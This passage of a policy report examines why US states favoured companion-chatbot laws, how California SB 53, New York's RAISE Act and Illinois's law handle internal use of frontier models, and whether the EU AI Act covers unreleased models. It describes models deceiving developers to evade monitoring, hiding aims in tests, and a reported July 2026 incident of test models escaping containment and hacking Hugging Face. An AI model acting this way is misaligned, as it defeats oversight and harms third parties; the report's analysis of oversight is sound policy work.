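Anthony Downs expected public interest to fade in any case. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a five-stage cycle. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, and people become confident that something can be done. They gradually realise what a solution would cost, and their interest declines. Finally, the problem enters a long period of low attention, with occasional revivals. Programmes that governments set up during the alarm tend to survive it, so a legislator who wants a chatbot law has good reason to act before the alarm fades.

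### When the media move legislatures

Later research found that news easily prompts speeches and parliamentary questions but changes laws and budgets less often. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, a 2006 review by Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst, found that studies had reached contradictory results, depending largely on what the researchers counted as a political response.

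Introducing a bill is somewhere in between. If coverage matters, we would expect it to affect which bills legislators introduce more than the share that pass. That fits the state figures, where the gap between chatbots and frontier AI first appears when legislators introduce bills.

The cleanest evidence that coverage itself matters comes from disaster relief. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters around the world. The US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how deadly an earthquake is, so the difference must come from the coverage. This finding may not carry over to chatbot laws, because officials can approve relief within days, while a law needs a majority in two chambers.

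Coverage can also lead to new policy without going through public opinion. Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues (1983), in *Media and Agenda Setting*, surveyed people before and after an NBC investigation into fraud in home health care. The programme changed what viewers and officials considered important, but the policy response came mostly from journalists and Senate staff who had been working together before the broadcast, rather than from public pressure. Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argued in *Media Reflect!* (2024) that news about policy follows public opinion and government decisions as well as influencing them.

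### What AI news is about

The most detailed counts of AI harms in the news end just as the chatbot lawsuits begin. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into seven categories, and an article could count in more than one. Of the 12,385 articles that mentioned at least one harm, 7,893 were American.

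In the United States, 37.3% of these articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31.1% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination, misinformation and AI system failures each appeared in about a fifth. The category that fits companion chatbots best, which includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, was the least covered, appearing in 9.3% of articles across the six countries.

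The category for AI system failures comes closest to the risks of frontier models, but it mixes very different stories. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable systems with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control. The sample is also skewed. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the relevant articles, partly because of paywalls, so they probably missed much of what legislators and their staff read.

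*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, covered 27 countries over the same period. Of 16,312 articles about harms, 14.2% mentioned cognitive risks, such as emotional harm and over-reliance, and 7.2% mentioned existential risks. These shares are rough because GPT-4o sorted articles less reliably than in the first study. But articles mentioned cognitive risks only about twice as often as existential risks, while chatbot bills in 2026 outnumbered frontier bills by something like 13 or 25 to one. Unless coverage changed enormously after October 2024, legislators favoured chatbots much more strongly than journalists did.

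News coverage changed in 2025, but apparently not by much. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) used data from the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm from AI. Incidents involving people's interactions with AI, including delusions that chatbots encouraged, increased in 2025, but malicious use had grown the most, eightfold since 2022. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents reported in 2025, mostly through frauds, scams and targeted manipulation.

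Coverage of AI in general is more about work than about companionship, even though ChatGPT features prominently in it. Carma, a company that sells media measurement, analyzed 12,000 articles from 2025 in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the coverage and Claude in 4%. Among the uses of AI that the articles discussed, the most common were automation (25%) and decision support (19%), while customer service and personal assistants together made up 13%.

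American newspapers don't seem especially alarmed about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared news from North America, China, India and the Middle East between 2022 and 2024. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of the same outlets' articles on other subjects. Cautionary lessons about AI were 15 percentage points more common in North American coverage than elsewhere, but the generally gloomier tone of North American news accounted for two thirds of that difference.

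Nor did legislators get their interest in chatbots from AI researchers. *Brainrot* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only 10 were about cognitive and mental health harms such as addiction and the loss of skills. (Psychologists, who study these harms more, mostly publish elsewhere.)

### The missing count

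No published count separates news about consumer chatbots from news about AI companies' internal use of their models, automated AI research or the agents that businesses run. The closest figure is from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classed only 2% of the reported incidents then in the dataset (roughly 24 of about 1,200) as happening before deployment.

Even those 24 may have little to do with internal use. Harm from collecting training data happens before deployment, when nobody is using the model yet, and a model that staff use every day might be classified as already deployed. The classification is automatic, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first check against human reviewers that covered only ten incidents.

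A small research team could produce the missing count. It would take national news and news from state capitals between January 2024 and December 2026, and group together all the reports of the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that already does this with more than 150,000 articles a day, which solves the problem of reprints. Two people would then code a sample of events for three things:

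- where the AI system was running: in a consumer product, in a business's own operations or inside the company that developed it
- what harm the story described
- who started the story: a court, a company, a journalist or a lawmaker

An AI model could code the rest once it agreed with the two people about as often as they agreed with each other. The team would compare the weekly totals with the dates on which legislators in each state introduced bills. It would have to leave out stories about the bills themselves, because it could otherwise mistake coverage prompted by the bills for a cause of them.

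### What the public names first

The most useful polls for this question let people answer in their own words. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults between June 9 and 15, 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Of that group, 27% gave the erosion of human abilities and connections as their main reason, 18% named false or unreliable information, 17% worried about people's ability to control AI, and 11% named crime and other malicious use.

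Companion chatbots might fall under the lost connections category, but Pew's examples for it are laziness and weaker thinking. Internal use might fall under the control category, which accounts for about 10% of all adults. But one man Pew quoted in that category worried that society would regulate too slowly, which could apply to any kind of AI.

Job loss came first in another open-ended poll. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports on 1,741 voters surveyed between February 5 and 18, 2026, while states were rushing to introduce chatbot bills. Asked how AI would change things over the next five years, about one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or more concentrated wealth. Misinformation came second and the decline of human skills third. In the same poll, 63% of voters had never heard of Anthropic, so they are unlikely to ask their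 legislators what it does with its unreleased models.

When pollsters supply a list of concerns about AI, the ranking depends on what they include. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a poll in which electricity costs ranked above job loss, 29% to 21%. Job loss ranked first among the fears of 51,993 Americans whom YouGov surveyed for Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder.

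People do worry about children when a pollster mentions them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, "what type of impact" AI would have in different areas over the next ten years. For children's safety online, 61% expected a negative impact, compared with 58% for jobs and 69% for privacy. None of the 13 areas that Annenberg asked about in 2026 concerned what AI companies do internally. A legislator who sponsors a chatbot bill can therefore expect voters to approve of it, though few voters would have raised the subject themselves.

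General worry about AI can't explain why chatbot laws surged only in 2026. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center, and then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026.

### From two lawsuits to state laws

The story that moved legislators began in February 2024, when Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida after months of conversations with a character on the companion app Character.AI. Garcia sued the developer that October, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. On October 23, The New York Times published "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?", which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites.

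The first bills followed quickly. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia later spoke in support of it. New York adopted companion chatbot rules in May as part of its state budget.

A second, much larger wave of coverage came that August. Reuters reported on August 14 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) records that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, which the BBC covered on August 18. The National Association of Attorneys General wrote to technology companies about "predatory artificial intelligence products", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). On August 26, Adam Raine's parents sued ChatGPT's developer in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their 16-year-old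 son had died by suicide in April after long conversations with the chatbot.

The federal government responded within three weeks. On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots and limit the harm to children. On September 16 Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. The same day, a law firm announced three more lawsuits against Character.AI. The California legislature passed SB 243 in the week of the FTC's orders, and Governor Newsom signed it on October 13.

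In December the attorneys general sent a second letter, about chatbots that encourage delusions. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government called it "seminal" because it showed that more than 40 states were looking at the issue. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. By then chatbots had become the top category of state AI bills for 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm*, which compared the rush of bills to earlier ones over election and intimate deepfakes.

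### Did the coverage cause the laws?

The order of events fits the idea that news coverage drives lawmaking, though it fits better for 2026 than for 2025. SB 243 and New York's rules were both under way before the wave of coverage in August and September 2025, and the only major news story they could have followed was the Garcia case. Most state legislatures meet in the first months of the year, so the wave could not have had much effect on bills until January 2026, when bills multiplied.

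The evidence that publicity mattered to lawmakers is much better than the evidence that the amount of coverage did. The deaths alone can't quite explain why both journalists and legislators responded. Almost nobody outside the family could respond to the death of Garcia's son during the eight months before the lawsuit, and somebody had to make it public. But a legislator needs to hear about a case only once, and could hear about it from a parent, a lawyer or a colleague.

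News stories about chatbots seem to have had little effect on lawmakers when there was no victim. In February 2023 The New York Times published Kevin Roose's long and disturbing conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It was one of the most widely discussed AI stories of that year, but no state passed a companion chatbot law until 2025. Later stories added a dead child, a grieving parent and a company to blame. Kristen Mathews, a technology lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, said of protecting young people that "it's resonating most with people".

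Lawmakers and lawyers also prompted much of the coverage. The BBC story of August 18 was about a senator's investigation. The hearing was news because senators held it, and the law firm's announcement that day looks like an attempt to take advantage of the hearing. This resembles the home health care case, in which journalists and Senate staff worked together while the public mostly watched.

Some legislators may not have needed the news to learn about problems with chatbots. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, and more than half used them regularly. Legislators can hear about the problem from their own teenage children or from constituents who have them. Agenda-setting research generally finds that news matters less for subjects people know from experience, so it should matter more for AI companies'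 internal use of their models, which almost nobody outside the companies can observe.

Copying could also explain the timing of the January 2026 bills. After October 2025, legislators elsewhere could work from the text of California's law, and several did. The law and the wave of news coverage came within weeks of each other, so the dates alone can't show which one led to the bills.

Even if news coverage made legislators more interested in chatbots, they didn't necessarily lose interest in frontier AI. Two weeks after the hearing, Hawley introduced two AI bills in one week, as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* reports. One would let parents and other consumers sue over harm from AI products. The other would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems for federal testing before deployment, partly to look for signs that people could lose control of them.

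The disaster relief study suggests a better test than comparing dates. In some states, a hurricane or a close election will have pushed the chatbot lawsuits out of the local news in autumn 2025. If legislators there introduced fewer chatbot bills in January than legislators in similar states with quieter news, coverage had an effect of its own. If they introduced just as many, the parents, the attorneys general and California's example were probably enough to prompt the bills without it.

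## What do US state laws make companies disclose about internal use?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover internal use, but most of what companies must disclose about it goes confidentially to a state agency. Companies must publish their general policy on internal use, and a report on a particular model only when they release that model. These laws might never produce a public document about a model that stays inside the company. State agencies receive companies' summaries, usually every three months, but have no right to see the test results behind them. Illinois will go furthest by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028.

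### Who California's law covers

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed the year before.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 8,000 years to do that many, and 30,000 such chips would need about three months. The threshold therefore leaves out universities and most startups.

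A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish or report how they manage internal use.

Revenue is an odd test for a law that covers unreleased models. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its model only to build a better one would not count as a large developer unless it had a high-revenue affiliate. It would still have to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a large developer to cover "well-resourced" developers.

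SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if the company never releases it.

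The definition does not include the speed of AI research, and SB 53 has no provision on automated AI research. A company whose models doubled the pace of its research would have nothing to report unless it assessed whether the faster pace made a catastrophe more likely.

### The duties on internal use

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they handle catastrophic risk. Three of its ten required topics concern models inside the company. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models from outsiders and its own staff, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

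SB 53 lists the topics a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to commit to on each, and it does not require a safety test before staff start using a model. However, a company has to follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A promise to test every new model before any employee uses it therefore becomes enforceable. Promising to review models "where appropriate" is much less risky, so companies have a reason to be vague. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it.

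Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule.

SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain. As worded, it does not require a company to name the model, say when staff started using it or describe what they use it for. A company that made no assessment arguably has nothing to summarise, although it would then have trouble showing that it had followed its framework.

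A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
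- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last is the most relevant to internal use because it does not require a victim. But deception does not count if it happens during a test designed to bring it out.

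The state can also learn about internal use from employees. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

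The whistleblower protections cover only the few employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who uses an unreleased model all day to write training code probably doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of law, but a dangerous use of a model may not violate any law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

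### What the public can see

The public can read a company's framework and, when the company releases a model, a transparency report about that model. Companies may redact both to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The transparency report includes the model's intended uses, risk assessment results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies do not have to disclose in it how long staff used the model before release or what happened during that use.

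The internal-use summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Each year, starting on January 1, 2027, it must send the governor and the legislature a report with anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. It does not have to send such a report on the internal-use summaries.

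There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them, and companies may be franker in private. But secrecy also limits how much the law can draw lawmakers' attention to internal use. SB 53 allows state officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not list the summaries among the documents they can pass on. A California legislator choosing which AI bills to sponsor might therefore know no more about internal use than the public does, even if every company had submitted its summaries on time.

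### A model that staff use for six weeks

Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. Contractors and outside testers can therefore work on a model for months before the public report is due.

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model on February 1, 2027, and its staff start using it that day for coding and research. On February 22 the company discovers that the model has been hiding its actions from monitoring, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident. The company fixes the problem and releases the model on March 15. It sends its summaries to the state at the end of each calendar quarter. The duties under SB 53 would fall on these dates:

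| Date | If the company releases the model | If it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1 | The company's public framework already applies | Same |
| February 1: internal use starts | The company must carry out any review that its framework promises before extensive internal use | Same |
| February 22: company discovers the deception | The 15-day period for reporting it starts | Same |
| March 9 | Confidential incident report is due | Same |
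| March 15: release | Public report on the model is due | Nothing is due |
| March 31 | Confidential summary of internal-use assessments is due | Same |
| June 30 and each later quarter | Summary of any further assessments is due | Same |
| January 1, 2028 | State's yearly incident report is due, with the details anonymised | Same |

Without the deception, the company would not have had to disclose anything about this model to outsiders until March 15. The state would have received the confidential summary 16 days after the public report came out.

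That order depends on when internal use starts. A quarter lasts about 91 days and six weeks is 42, so a six-week period that starts on a random day includes a reporting date about 46% of the time. If Anthropic reported at the end of each calendar quarter, its six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview included a reporting date, and it would have had to send California a summary on March 31, a week before it announced the model.

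If the company never releases the model, the only difference is on March 15, the one date on which the public would have learned about it. No provision of SB 53 directly required Anthropic to tell the public about its unreleased Model 2. But if a company's framework promises more than the law requires, the company has to keep that promise.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and an agreed amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaces the original text with California's definitions, thresholds and ten framework topics (New York State Senate, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

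Illinois's law also takes effect on that date, although some duties don't begin until 2028. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The details below come from the engrossed bill, the version its first chamber passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

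| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
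| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

Under both newer laws, the 72 hours start when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In the example, the report would be due on February 25 instead of March 9, and the state would learn about the deception while the model was in its fourth week of internal use.

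New York's law requires companies to register before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state. They must give their owners, offices and contact people, and the state publishes a list of the companies. The register will show which companies the law covers, but because they don't have to disclose their models, it won't show whether any of them has an unreleased model stronger than anything on sale.

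New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A popular chatbot almost certainly meets this condition, but an unreleased model might not if it runs only in California, for staff who all work there. Whether one employee in a New York office would bring the model under the law depends on how the state interprets "operating".

New York gives its agency more power than California does. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, can write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements. It can also share the internal-use summaries with other parts of government, which SB 53 does not authorize California's disaster agency to do.

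Illinois requires an annual audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine considers the state's most notable addition. A large developer must hire an independent auditor, with no financial interest in the company, to check whether it followed the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

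Such an audit could show that staff used a model for weeks before the company did the review it had promised. But a company could pass by following a weak framework, because the audit tests compliance rather than safety. The state receives only the redacted copy of the report, and any further access it requests is also subject to redactions.

### California's auditing laws of 2026

In 2026 California passed two laws about those who would carry out such checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence.

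The governor's office describes SB 813 and AB 1405 in terms of AI systems and models, without limiting either law to released ones, so an approved organisation could presumably assess a model that only a company's staff use. But neither law appears to require a company to hire an auditor. In November 2026, recommendations from a state agency and a group of outside experts listed mandatory third-party oversight as a new measure, which suggests that SB 813 had left it voluntary. AB 1405 covers auditors who check compliance with other state laws, and SB 53 requires no audit. SB 813 and AB 1405 will probably matter for an unreleased model only if the company volunteers for an audit or the legislature later makes audits compulsory.

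### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how AI laws treat internal use: unclear scope, fixed reporting dates for systems that change constantly, and no independent check on what companies report. They examined the laws as of January 2026, before Illinois passed its own.

Their main concern about the scope of the state laws was that the word "extensively" is undefined. Illinois has since copied the word, also without a definition. A company could measure extensive use by the number of staff, the hours of use or how much it relies on the results, and these measures could give different answers. The gap affects only the provision about reviewing assessments before a decision to use a model, because the word appears nowhere else. The duties to manage risks from internal use, send summaries and report incidents apply even when only one team is using the model.

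The three laws also don't define "internal use", which matters more. A company could argue that a model still being tested is not yet in use. New York's office could settle the question by issuing a rule, but California would probably need to amend its law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general make rules on key definitions, but the final law only has the Department of Technology send the legislature recommended changes.

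Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem of fixed dates with a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, by training it further, giving it new tools and using it for more kinds of work. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, nothing requires it to report before the end of the quarter. Staff may also make several versions of the system, which then develop separately.

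The newer laws improve on this only slightly. New York and Illinois can refuse a company's request to report less often, whereas California lets the company choose any reasonable schedule. The 72-hour deadline is short, but it applies only when something has gone wrong. Weekly summaries would help less than requiring a new report whenever a model gained an important ability or more access to the company's systems. The European Union's code of practice has triggers of this kind, but Kwon and Casper point out that companies still decide which changes are important enough.

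Opinions differ on whether SB 53 provides an independent check on companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law as relying on companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

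The wording of SB 53 supports the critics' view. The attorney general can sue and the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives neither a new power to test a model, visit a company or demand the assessment behind a summary. This is the most serious of the three gaps for internal use, because customers and journalists can't check the company's account either.

The Illinois audits should close part of this gap from 2028. They could also help the other two states, because the framework requirements are almost word for word the same in all three. If an Illinois auditor finds that a company ignored its framework on internal use, the attorneys general of California and New York will have a good reason to investigate.

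### A standard for internal-use reports

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed in a guide by Delaney and Maheshwari a standard for what reports on internal use should cover. The guide's three factors are means, motive and opportunity.

In the example above, a report on the model's means would describe whether it could find security flaws, write working attack code or copy itself to another computer. The section on motive would include the deception in February and any other evidence of aims its developers did not intend. Opportunity would depend on which code and weights the model could reach, whether it could start training runs, and how closely people or other software watched it. The company would assess its employees similarly. An engineer with access to an unrestricted model and its weights has more opportunity to cause harm than one who can only send the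 model questions.

Such a format would make the summaries much more useful because officials could compare them over time and across companies. If a company answered the same questions in March and June, an official could see that the model had gained access to the training code in between, even if no single change had seemed important. New York's office can consider extra reporting requirements, so it might be able to require the format. California's disaster agency designs the channel companies use to send their summaries, so it could at least suggest one.

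Even in a better format, the answers could be wrong. Motive is the hardest factor to judge, because a model that had learned to hide its aims could behave well in tests. METR's reviewers had such doubts about Anthropic's report, even though they saw far more evidence than a state summary would contain.

### SB 53's first year

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this triggered California's SB 53, and OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

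Under the definitions, a model breaking into another company's computers is not by itself a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, generally death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth requires the model to deceive its own developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and a model can attack a third party without doing so.

A month after the July hack, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, including behaviour that could get a model past another organisation's defences and put that organisation's private data at risk. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. The proposal would cover a similar hack, but would not necessarily make the internal-use summaries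 more detailed or allow anyone to check them.

California's recommendations of November 2026 go further. According to the governor's office, they would require independent testing and verification during training and development as well as deployment, and would expand incident reporting. If the legislature adopted them, a company could no longer delay outside checks by using a model only internally.

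There is still a case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues likewise see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and they treat basic choices as still open, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also conclude that California needs to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

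SB 53 has so far given the public little evidence about internal use. Most of what outsiders learned in 2026 came from the companies' own reports and from METR's reviews. State officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries, but the law doesn't require the state to publish even how many it received. California's first yearly report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027. It could be almost empty because so few events meet the law's definition, even though several companies' models broke into outsiders' systems in 2026.

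## Does the EU AI Act apply to models that are never released?

The EU AI Act probably covers some models that companies never release, but its text is unclear. California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, while coverage under the EU Act depends on how a court would interpret definitions that legislators wrote mainly for products. The case for coverage is strongest when staff in the EU use a model for work that the company's products depend on, and weakest when the model is used only for research and only outside the EU.

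### The two triggers

The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, grew out of product safety law, in which duties usually begin when a product reaches the market. Under Article 2(1)(a), a provider (a company that develops AI) comes under the Act when it does any of three things, wherever it is based:

- places an AI system on the EU market
- puts an AI system into service in the EU
- places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market

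A model here is the trained network, and a system is a model plus the software that lets it take in information and act. Claude is a model, and a coding tool that lets it read files and run commands is a system. Frontier models count as general-purpose because they can do many different tasks well.

Placing something on the market means making it available there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service is broader, since Article 3(11) defines it as supplying a system for first use to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and never sells it therefore puts the system into service when its staff start using it. An AI company that gives its European staff an unreleased coding agent seems to do the same.

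That alone would add little to the AI company's obligations, because the duties on systems depend on what people use them for. For example, screening job applicants could bring strict duties while filtering spam would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The duties that matter for internal use are those on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. But for general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market, not putting them into service. Most of the legal argument is about whether that omission exempts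 models that are never released.

### The argument for coverage

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, makes the fullest case for coverage, while calling the question open. (Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the same analysis, so it is not a second opinion.) The main argument has three steps:

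1. A company that lets its EU staff use an unreleased agent supplies a system for its own use, and so puts it into service.
2. The agent contains a general-purpose model. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, covers a provider that builds its own model into its own system. Once the provider puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
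3. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply to the model inside the agent.

Step 2 would cover nearly all internal use, because a model without tools can't do much. A model that runs experiments overnight, for example, needs access to code, computing power and a way to start jobs, which makes it part of a system.

Pistillo suggests other ways the Act could apply. Article 2(1)(b) covers anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, which could include an American company's engineers in a European office. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. If an agent in California produced a research result and colleagues in Paris used it, the Act might apply. But both provisions concern systems rather than models, so they trigger the duties on frontier models only when read with Recital 97.

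A bolder reading of "placing on the market" would include use in the company's own business. There is a precedent in the EU's deforestation regulation, which defines commercial activity in roughly that way. But Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between the two triggers.

Another argument for covering unreleased models is that excluding them would have a strange result. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to a company's narrow tools but not to its most capable models, even though the Act places extra duties on the most capable models.

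### The research exemptions

Two exemptions could still exclude internal use from the Act. One, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. If internal use counts as putting a model into service, this exemption ends when staff start relying on the model for real work. On that reading, it would cover training the model but not using it to write training code for its successor. It is still unclear which stages of training and testing the exemption covers.

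Article 2(6), the harder provision, exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Although automated AI research seems to fit this description, Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, mainly because of the word "sole". A frontier model that designs experiments and also helps the legal department has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the resulting system is in use.

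The difficult case is a model that a company builds only to improve its next model. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research happens in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Using a frontier model to make more efficient use of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

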